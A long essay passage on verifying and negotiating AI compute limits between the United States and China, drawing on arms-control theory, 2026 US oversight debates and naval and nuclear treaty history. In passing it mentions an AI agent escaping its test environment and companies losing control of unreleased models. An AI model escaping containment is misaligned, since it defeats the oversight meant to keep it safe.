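Arms races waste money on both sides, and a state that isn't arming could prove it by letting its rival inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states rarely do this. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain it, because enough inspectors could dispel that fear. The problem is that inspectors would see more than whether the state is arming.

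In the model, one state can arm, and the other can respond by arming too or going to war. For a deal to work, inspections must make cheating so likely to fail that it isn't worth trying, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If proving compliance takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

How much openness it takes depends on how fast a cheat could succeed. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitoring catches one that hasn't succeeded yet. Success is worth *G*, trying costs *k*, and the cheat forfeits benefits worth *S* if the other side finds out. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay when

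*S*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose *G* is 60, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. If the secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring needs only a 17% chance of catching it. If the effort has a 30% chance, monitoring needs a 79% chance. So if AI begins to speed up AI research, a country will have to accept much closer monitoring before its rival can trust it.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the side effects of inspection are a main reason arms control is rare. They found this problem in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

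Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Inspections that could have proved he had disarmed would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. Many American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. If China refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, it could likewise be hiding a violation or protecting its security.

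Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. It then decided that it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks it asked for access to only one Soviet production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments came to regard the risk as small and signed the treaty in 1987.

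### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe, whose proposal for recognisable military systems came up earlier, have studied which technologies make this problem worst. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty.

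| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: close inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: hardly any agreements |

West Germany accepted nuclear inspections, although its officials had worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use visits to nuclear plants for industrial espionage. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting an AI data centre could reveal more, because the same centre might serve a bank, a carmaker and an army within an hour.

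Vaynman and Volpe consider AI a widespread technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They propose that governments agree on how they may use AI rather than on what AI they may have, but a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Their forecast fits a ban on military AI better than a cap on training. If a cap covers every large training run, inspectors needn't know whether the army or a bank ordered a run, but civilian users lose too. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but it would have meant giving up cars and lorries. A cap that affected only the few largest training runs would cost the economy much less.

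Even a cap of this kind would bring inspectors into buildings that also do military work. The two countries could move that work to separate sites that are closed to inspectors, but those sites would then be an obvious place to cheat. They could perhaps limit the electricity supply to those sites and check it from outside.

### What each side has to hide

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to keep models, data and code confidential. A finished model's weights are the most obvious secret, since anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithms may be harder to protect because an inspector can memorise an idea. If inspections gave Chinese labs methods worth two months of progress, America's lead in public models would shrink from about four months to about two, although America would still have far more chips.

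Inspections could expose chip designs if inspectors need to understand a chip before they trust its security features. They could also endanger military customers even if nobody steals any technology, because a visitor who learned which buildings served the armed forces, and where their power came from, would know what to sabotage in a crisis.

The two governments probably have different fears. The United States is ahead in models and chips, so it has more technical secrets to lose. China's concerns may be closer to Saddam's. The State Council wants AI to help with public security and control of the internet, and foreign inspectors might learn how the party watches its critics. Beijing may also want to hide how few chips it has, or how many of them were smuggled. British ministers resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because inspectors would have seen what one minister called the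 "bareness of the cupboard". If France had known how low British stocks were, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

The United States would probably lose less than China by declaring its chips, because building permits and company reports already reveal much about American data centres. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union, so it favoured cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted.

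Both countries would lose less if inspectors could confirm a fact without seeing the evidence behind it. The hashes and neutral data centres described earlier are meant to make this possible. None of this technology is mature, and barely 50 people in the world work on it, by one optimistic count in Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It also cannot hide the site from the people who install the equipment.

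The two countries could also leave inspections to a third party that reported only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both would have to believe it was impartial and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it. That would be hard to believe after US intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy.

### Who gains from a limit

Suppose America has 1,000 units of computing power and China has 100. The resulting ratio of 10 to 1 is close to current estimates. Even if both sides obeyed perfectly and no secrets leaked, a limit could leave them in very different positions:

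| Rule for both countries | America | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| A ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| A cut of half | 500 | 50 | 10 to 1 |
| A cut of 50 units | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 |
| Growth of 100 units a year, after five years | 1,500 | 600 | 2.5 to 1 |
| No training run may use more than 10 units | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 overall, 1 to 1 in the largest run |

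Setting the same ceiling for both countries would take away 90% of America's computing power and none of China's. Cutting both by the same percentage would keep the ratio between them exactly the same. Letting both add the same amount of computing power each year would remove most of America's relative advantage after five years.

A cap on the size of single training runs would still leave America with more computing power than China. Once each country has started one run of the maximum size, America has 990 units left and China has 90, a ratio of 11 to 1. America could use the rest to test ideas, serve customers and run copies of its existing models as researchers. If it found better algorithms, it could soon train a better model than China's within the same cap. An American government that wanted to slow down without giving up its lead would probably prefer this kind of limit, and China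 would have good reason to ask for a limit on research as well.

A limit on ability, such as Pachocki's perplexity limit, would instead let the country that is behind catch up. If America reaches the limit eight months before China, it has eight months to benefit from being first. After that, both countries have equally capable models by that measure until the limit rises, though America could still run more copies.

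Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating arms limits: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have usually pursued several of them at once. Coe and Vaynman cite Maurer's finding that Washington favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. An American proposal to limit AI could likewise be both a sincere attempt to reduce the danger and an attempt to stay ahead.

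### How much a cheat could gain

A country that complies also needs to know how much ground it could lose before it detects cheating and restarts its own research. Suppose both countries stop when America is eight months ahead, and China secretly starts again. America takes three months to find out and another two to restart its research. If China progresses at its old pace during those five months, America is still three months ahead.

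In general, the remaining lead is the original lead minus the product of the cheating country's pace and the total delay. A pace of 1 is the speed at which both countries were progressing before they stopped.

| Lead when both stop | Pace of the cheat | Months to detect and resume | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1 | 5 | 3 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 months |
| 8 months | 2 | 5 | China ahead by 2 months |
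| 4 months | 1 | 5 | China ahead by 1 month |
| 8 months | 1 | 14 | China ahead by 6 months |

A secret project would probably be slower than an open one because it could use only the chips it had managed to hide. It might be faster if it was repeating work American labs had already done, or if AI had started to speed up research. America's lead in public models is now about four months, so it would need to detect the breach and resume its own work in less than four months to stay ahead of a secret project that kept up the pace of research before the agreement. America could shorten the delay by keeping its research teams together and its chips ready to use, though this would also make it easier for it to break the agreement.

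China has no such margin. If the United States cheated for the same five months, its lead would grow from eight months to 13. China might therefore demand faster detection than the United States needs.

### Why the weaker side might refuse

Under any limit that preserved the 10-to-1 ratio, China would have to promise to stay behind. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues more generally that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States benefits from the present order and wants stability, while its rivals want to change that order. This goes too far, since the Soviet Union also wanted to change the world order and still signed several arms control treaties, but those treaties didn't require it to accept a tenth of America's strength.

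However, refusing a freeze wouldn't make China any stronger. It would still have a tenth of America's computing power, and it might fall further behind if Washington's latest controls worked. A freeze would appeal to a Chinese leader who expected the gap to widen, but not to one who expected Huawei to close it. American leaders have reason to wait if they expect the gap to widen. Agreement should therefore be easiest when each government fears that delay would help the other.

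The United States could also give China a reason to accept monitoring by easing its limits on chip exports. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they could replace some bans with narrower rules. Chinese companies could then buy more good chips for hospitals and factories. The United States would gain information from monitoring, but it would lose some of its advantage in computing power and therefore part of its lead.

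### Which measures cost the most

The following list ranks measures by how much they could weaken America's relative position, from least to most. The order is approximate, because a badly run version of a measure early in the list could weaken it more than a careful version of a later one.

| Measure | What China would learn | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Nothing | Negative, since it protects the lead, though strict rules slow researchers |
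| Reporting and testing at home | Nothing, unless officials leak | Usually days or weeks |
| Incident alerts to China | How a system failed, and perhaps a hint of what it can do | Small |
| Declarations by both countries | The number and location of chips | Small for America, probably larger for China |
| Foreign inspections | Anything from serial numbers to algorithms | Small if they only count chips, months if methods leak |
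| Binding caps | Little beyond what inspections reveal | Anything from none to the whole lead |

Sharing incident alerts is worthwhile for the leading country. If American engineers find out how an AI agent escaped from its test environment, telling Chinese labs would help them prevent a similar accident but do little to help them build a better model. The American company would have to leave out details that revealed a new capability, both to protect its lead and because news of a rival's progress can make a close race more dangerous.

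The Institute for Progress published a longer list of measures that would give up little of a country's lead on 6 August 2026. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made 23 recommendations in response to the lab employees' statement of the previous month. One of its five criteria was that a measure shouldn't systematically put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. Seven of the recommendations are meant to extend the American lead, for instance by closing gaps in the chip controls and protecting model weights. Six would develop verification technology, including a data centre built to be fully verifiable. Only two involve working with other countries, and none would impose a cap.

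Fist and Khan also propose that American companies publish more about the general science of AI progress. They think this would hardly change the balance with China, because most frontier labs there already understand it, but they make an exception for new breakthroughs. This seems reasonable for broad trends, but companies would have to decide when a trend included a useful trick, and they would have a commercial reason to call everything a breakthrough.

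The list only partly avoids the problem of relative position. The Institute for Progress wants the government to encourage companies to shift staff and chips to safety research, defences and useful products if automated research becomes too dangerous. This needn't slow innovation as a whole, but a Chinese lab that kept using its chips for automated research could catch up in that field. Fist and Khan want verification to be ready before anyone needs it because they accept that rules for American companies alone could put those companies at a disadvantage.

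### Oversight at home

Even domestic testing, from which China learns nothing, has raised concerns about the US lead. Trump cancelled the signing of his first order on the subject on 21 May 2026 because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He had reportedly just had calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

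The narrower order that Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The results determine which models the government gets 30 days of early access to. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order also requires protection of companies' intellectual property and safeguards against disloyal insiders, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

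Critics doubted the system would stay voluntary. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the order was preparing the way for licences. By December he looked at least partly right. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

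The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would go further. It would require safety plans and incident reports, fine companies that broke the rules, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that it would also place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

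The industry's main objection to such rules is that they slow down the leading country. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 report that lobbyists had turned Congress against regulation by arguing that "strict safety rules would hand America's AI edge to China". The companies have since accepted some oversight. In June 2026 OpenAI supported mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but it didn't want the evaluators to be able to block a release. Anthropic, which has called for slowing frontier AI development, circulated a draft bill in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a rival proposal in the House.

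How much a review slows America depends on when it happens. If every model waits 30 days before release, the delays don't add up, because the company can train the next model in the meantime. The lead in public models would shrink once, from about four months to three, while the lead inside the labs would hardly change. The public lead might shrink by less, since Chinese labs that rely on distilling American models would have to wait too.

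Requiring a review before a company may use its own model slows development more, because each model helps to build the next. With three new models a year, a 30-day wait for each could add up to 90 days of delay a year. The actual delay would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models, as they did during Anthropic's delay. But the government would also learn the most from this review. According to the policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed.

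Placing evaluators inside the labs could be a good compromise. They could test a new model while researchers were already using it, so work would stop only if the evaluators found something dangerous. That stoppage could last much longer than 30 days, which is presumably what worries the companies. The evaluators would also give Chinese intelligence a few more people to try to recruit.

There is little sign so far that oversight has caused America to lose its lead. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first year after California passed its transparency law for frontier AI. By Epoch's latest estimate, open models, many of them Chinese, have if anything fallen slightly further behind. This doesn't show that stricter rules would be harmless, because publishing information takes up much less of a lab's time than getting a licence. But Chinese companies also face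 government checks before they release many AI services, so a month-long American review wouldn't give them a full month's advantage.

Under voluntary oversight, a company that agrees to tests can lose customers to one that refuses. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits, and complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Binding rules would at least treat American competitors alike. They could also protect the national lead if they included strict security standards, because the theft of a frontier model would hurt America far more than a month spent on testing.

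## Naval and nuclear limits that tried to fix relative strength

Rival powers feared losing ground under arms limits long before AI, but from the 1920s on they still signed agreements that set their strength relative to one another, first in battleships and later in nuclear missiles. Some of these agreements lasted for decades.

The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments often keep competing after they sign arms control treaties. A treaty can shift the rivalry to an area where one side is stronger, turn a contest over the number of weapons into one over their quality, or delay the contest until one side is better prepared. If limits usually work this way, an AI treaty would redirect the race more than end it.

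| Agreement | In force | Limit | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Battleship tonnage of 5:5:3 for America, Britain and Japan | No inspections |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | About 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet missile launchers | Satellites and other national technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence bases each, later one | The same |
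| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, plus inspections until 2001 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites, plus up to 18 inspections a year until 2020 |

### The battleship ratio

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington at the invitation of Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), which they signed and which is printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed America and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Each navy had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war and another 12 months to finish scrapping them.

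Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and the US Navy wanted to hold it to 50%. They settled on 60%. The gap between the two positions was 105,000 tons, or three battleships of the largest permitted size.

The Americans were reading Japan's cables during the talks. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, Herbert Yardley's codebreakers deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages and learned the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, rates their findings as "of mixed importance", and Hughes seems to have used them mainly to confirm a plan he had already made. Spying can still affect the terms a country gets, as well as its ability to check that the other side keeps them.

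Japan had good reasons to accept less than it wanted. An unlimited race would have strained its economy, and America could afford to build far more ships. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. A Chinese leader who expected America's lead in chips to grow would be in much the same position.

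In return, Japan got an agreement that the three largest navies would not strengthen many of their island bases in the Pacific. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no well-defended American port west of Hawaii. America also had two oceans to cover, while Japan kept its navy in the Pacific, so the balance of forces in a war near Japan would have been rather different from the treaty's ratio. If America could send only 60% of its battleships, the two sides would have been evenly matched.

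The treaty had no inspectors. Governments could count each other's battleships using attachés' reports and published budgets, because battleships took years to build in large shipyards, but they couldn't establish exactly how much a ship weighed. Japan later built cruisers well over the weight limit without admitting it.

Most of the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit their number, and navies responded by building them right up to the permitted size. Britain and Japan laid down their first 10,000-ton cruisers in 1924, and America followed in 1926. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this new race. A second, in London in 1930, limited cruisers and put off most new battleships until after 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

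The shift to aircraft carriers was less obvious but turned out to matter more. The Washington treaty called existing carriers "experimental", and it let each navy build two carriers from battleships or battlecruisers that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

By then the treaty had been out of force for five years. Many Japanese officers had come to see the ratio as an insult, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The treaty had kept battleship numbers down for well over a decade, but it lasted only while Japanese leaders preferred a fixed, inferior ratio to an unrestricted arms race.

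### Launchers, warheads and missile defences

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with about 650 more than America. American negotiators accepted this because the agreement didn't count bombers, in which America was ahead, or the number of warheads on each missile.

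America was already fitting several warheads to one missile. By replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with a model that carried three, it added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The contest had shifted from numbers to quality, and America led at first. But Soviet missiles were larger, and when the Soviet Union mastered the same technology in the mid-1970s, its biggest missiles could carry up to ten warheads each. American planners began to worry that their own missiles might not survive a first strike.

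The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, but Maurer's research shows that some of the Americans behind it wanted superiority. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build. They planned 12 sites, but in August 1969 the Senate approved funding for the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

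Laird and Packard then began to favour a strict limit, since it would stop the Soviet Union from building what Congress wouldn't fund in America. When Congress later seemed more willing to fund defences, the two men tried to get four American bases for every Soviet one. Nixon settled for equality. The treaty still let both sides test missile defences and research new kinds, and either could withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake.

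Other American officials supported the treaty because they thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them, since a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. The treaty gave these officials the limit they wanted immediately, but it also left Laird and Packard a chance to overtake the Soviet Union later. By the late 1990s, many of the treaty's conservative supporters thought the technology was ready. George W. Bush announced America's withdrawal in December 2001.

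An AI agreement could similarly win support in Washington from both people who want a pause and people who want time to prepare for the next stage. Beijing would presumably notice if the agreement protected American research and was easy to leave.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with the 1972 agreements using satellites and other national technical means. Moscow had refused inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). A complete ban on missile defences would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing.

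### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 set the same limit of zero for both sides, but the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy. It eliminated 1,846, and the United States eliminated 846. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) opens with Ronald Reagan and this treaty, and the unequal cuts fit an argument that arms control can bring an advantage.

But Moscow gained too. The American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter couldn't reach the United States. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev also hoped to abolish nuclear weapons eventually. Some observers think Gorbachev made such large concessions because he was politically weak and needed an agreement.

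For the first time, each country let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants. About 30 inspectors at each plant watched the fence and gates, and measured or X-rayed anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. They never entered the plant. This worked because a missile is a large object of known length that has to leave through a gate.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been good enough, especially its national technical means. A country has to fly a new missile to develop it, and radar can track the flight.

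The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty didn't cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or countries other than the two that negotiated it. China, which never signed it, built a large force of the types of missiles that America and Russia had given up. American officials cited that force as another reason to leave the treaty, so China's buildup contributed to its collapse.

### New START and the talks that followed

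New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It had no resident monitors, because American negotiators had reportedly found them expensive and not very useful. Inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on individual missiles, while the host country covered the warheads with soft cloth to hide their design. Earlier treaties had used complicated rules to assume a number of warheads for each type of missile.

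New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia on the weapons it counted. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of the new "exotic" ones that Vladimir Putin had announced. Some American experts wanted to extend the treaty only briefly unless Russia negotiated in good faith over the weapons it left out. The Biden administration extended it for five years without conditions in 2021.

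By then the pandemic had stopped inspectors from travelling, and inspections never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Trump said he wanted an "improved and modernized" replacement that included China.

China has little reason to accept a limit that fixes relative strength on American terms. It has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while America and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). America's advantage over China in warheads is therefore roughly 8 to 1, not far from its advantage in computing power.

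Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop building if America gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". Such a cut would leave America with about five times as many warheads as China. After the talks he said that a deal would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

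Xi left out one of China's usual conditions, that America and Russia make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals before China will negotiate. It is too early to tell whether he has dropped it. If Beijing applies the same condition to AI, it will probably ask America to reduce its computing power before China accepts a limit. Other disputes could also end the talks, as when China broke off its last nuclear discussions with America, begun in November 2023, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

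### Do governments plan where the race will go?

Maurer's argument fits the ABM Treaty best, because American records show what Laird and Packard hoped to gain before they gained it. With other agreements, it is easy to mistake the outcome for a plan, because almost every limit leaves some weapon unrestricted and one side usually turns out to be better at building it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* also describes the evidence about Soviet motives as limited and mixed, so most of what historians know about these calculations comes from the American side.

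Governments that did plan ahead often predicted badly. The Washington Naval Treaty moved competition into cruisers, which America was slow to build. America's lead in missiles with multiple warheads lasted only a few years. Under New START, Russia made more use of the treaty's gaps than America did.

This is a reason to doubt that a cap on training would preserve America's lead, even though America has ten times as many chips. A cap on the compute in a training run favours whoever gets the most out of each operation. Chinese labs have specialised in efficiency because they are short of chips, so the cap could shift the race towards something they already do well.

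### How long inspection took

Inspectors first visited missile sites in 1988, 16 years after the 1972 agreements, which relied only on satellites for verification. Inspections didn't cover longer-range missiles, which mattered more to both the United States and the Soviet Union, until START I in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, also expanded its inspections gradually, starting with research reactors and only later covering all the nuclear material that a country declared. In the agency's early years, governments would have regarded unannounced inspections as a violation of their sovereignty.

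Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems that resulted, which is encouraging, though few countries have tested them. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, he counts only one government accusation of a serious secret violation, the one about the Russian missile. An older version of the IAEA's system failed when Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while it was in force.

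The older system failed because its designers concentrated on declared sites. They assumed secret plants would be too hard to build, or that intelligence agencies would find and report them. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA negotiated wider powers. But each country had to accept them separately, and many still haven't.

Baker proposes that governments start with an incomplete AI verification system that they could strengthen quickly, while developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He thinks inspecting data centres could cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, a small sum for the AI industry.

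A monitoring system for AI that began in 2027 and developed as slowly as the one for missiles would not have inspectors until 2043. Baker and colleagues think a severe shock could bring faster cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. It helped produce a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. But no country had to admit inspectors under that ban, because distant sensors could detect the tests, and the first limits on missiles took another nine years.

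### What carries over to AI

The most useful similarity is that very few factories make the essential parts. Resident monitors watched only three missile plants, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. But the missile plants belonged to the countries that signed the treaties. Many of the chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States and China would need other governments to let inspectors in, and China doesn't recognise Taiwan's government.

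Large data centres are also easy to find, as missile silos were. The nuclear powers made weapons easier to find by agreeing not to hide them from satellites. They also made each type of missile look distinct and restricted where it could be kept. America and China could similarly agree to leave cooling equipment uncovered and keep their largest clusters at a few named sites. This would help each side monitor projects that use thousands of chips for months, but not small ones.

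Counting hardware is much less useful for AI. A treaty that limits the number of ships or missiles limits most of what they can do, although one missile can carry several warheads. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can run a better model next year, and anyone with enough of them can make another copy of a model in minutes. Developers can also test a new model indoors, so inspectors have no equivalent of the missile flights that radar can track.

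AI also changes too quickly for a fixed limit. MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. If that is right, a compute cap would have to tighten by a factor of 243 over five years, the length of SALT I's freeze, to hold capability constant. The naval powers took eight years to limit cruisers, but an AI agreement would need a permanent body that could change the limits every few months, and the parties would argue again over who gained from each change.

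Perhaps the biggest difference is that almost nobody outside the armed forces needed the weapons, whereas a limit on AI chips would also affect civilian users such as hospitals and banks.

A cap on the size of training runs would not affect most civilian users. It would resemble the naval limit on the size of cruisers, which did not limit how many a country could build, and would probably have a similar effect. Companies would train many models just below the cap, and the country with ten times as many chips could train ten times as many such models.

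## Races without working limits: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and biological weapons

The treaties on battleships and missiles limited weapons that both sides already had. An agreement on AGI would have to come before anyone had built it, or while only one country had it, and the precedents for that are worse. The United States built the atomic bomb to beat a German project that never got far, then couldn't agree with the Soviet Union on how to give the bomb up. A decade later, the United States hurried to close a missile gap that didn't exist. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme.

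### A race against nobody

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards a uranium bomb. Many refugee physicists joined the Manhattan Project, which began large-scale work in 1942, because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. That year the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists went on trying to build a small reactor. The United States therefore had almost no competition for most of the war, but nobody in Washington could be sure of that.

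In late 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which were good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb project. The first American test was still more than seven months away. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American project, but nearly everyone else kept working. The war with Japan was still on, although the Japanese bomb programme hadn't progressed far either, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

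The discovery came after America had built most of the factories it needed, and by then it had reasons besides fear of Germany to want a bomb. Similarly, the American labs would still be competing with each other even if the news about China were good.

Secrecy can alert rivals to the work it is meant to hide. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for scientists to hold back nuclear papers that might help Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on a method may give its rivals a similar hint.

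The American monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Military planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. But Soviet spies had been inside his project. The American government had also published an official account of it, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that a Russian translation helped Soviet scientists in 1946.

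America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb gave it less power than many officials had hoped. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, found that the bomb didn't help in negotiations with Moscow. Several generals wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but the public was tired of war and planners knew too little about Soviet sites to choose targets. The monopoly may well have helped to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't produce a growing lead. America tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later.

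The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years without coming to dominate the world, which is some evidence against the view that the first owner of AGI would. But bombs were slow to make, whereas a lab can copy a finished model in minutes, so four years alone with AGI could give a country a far larger advantage than four years alone with a few dozen bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

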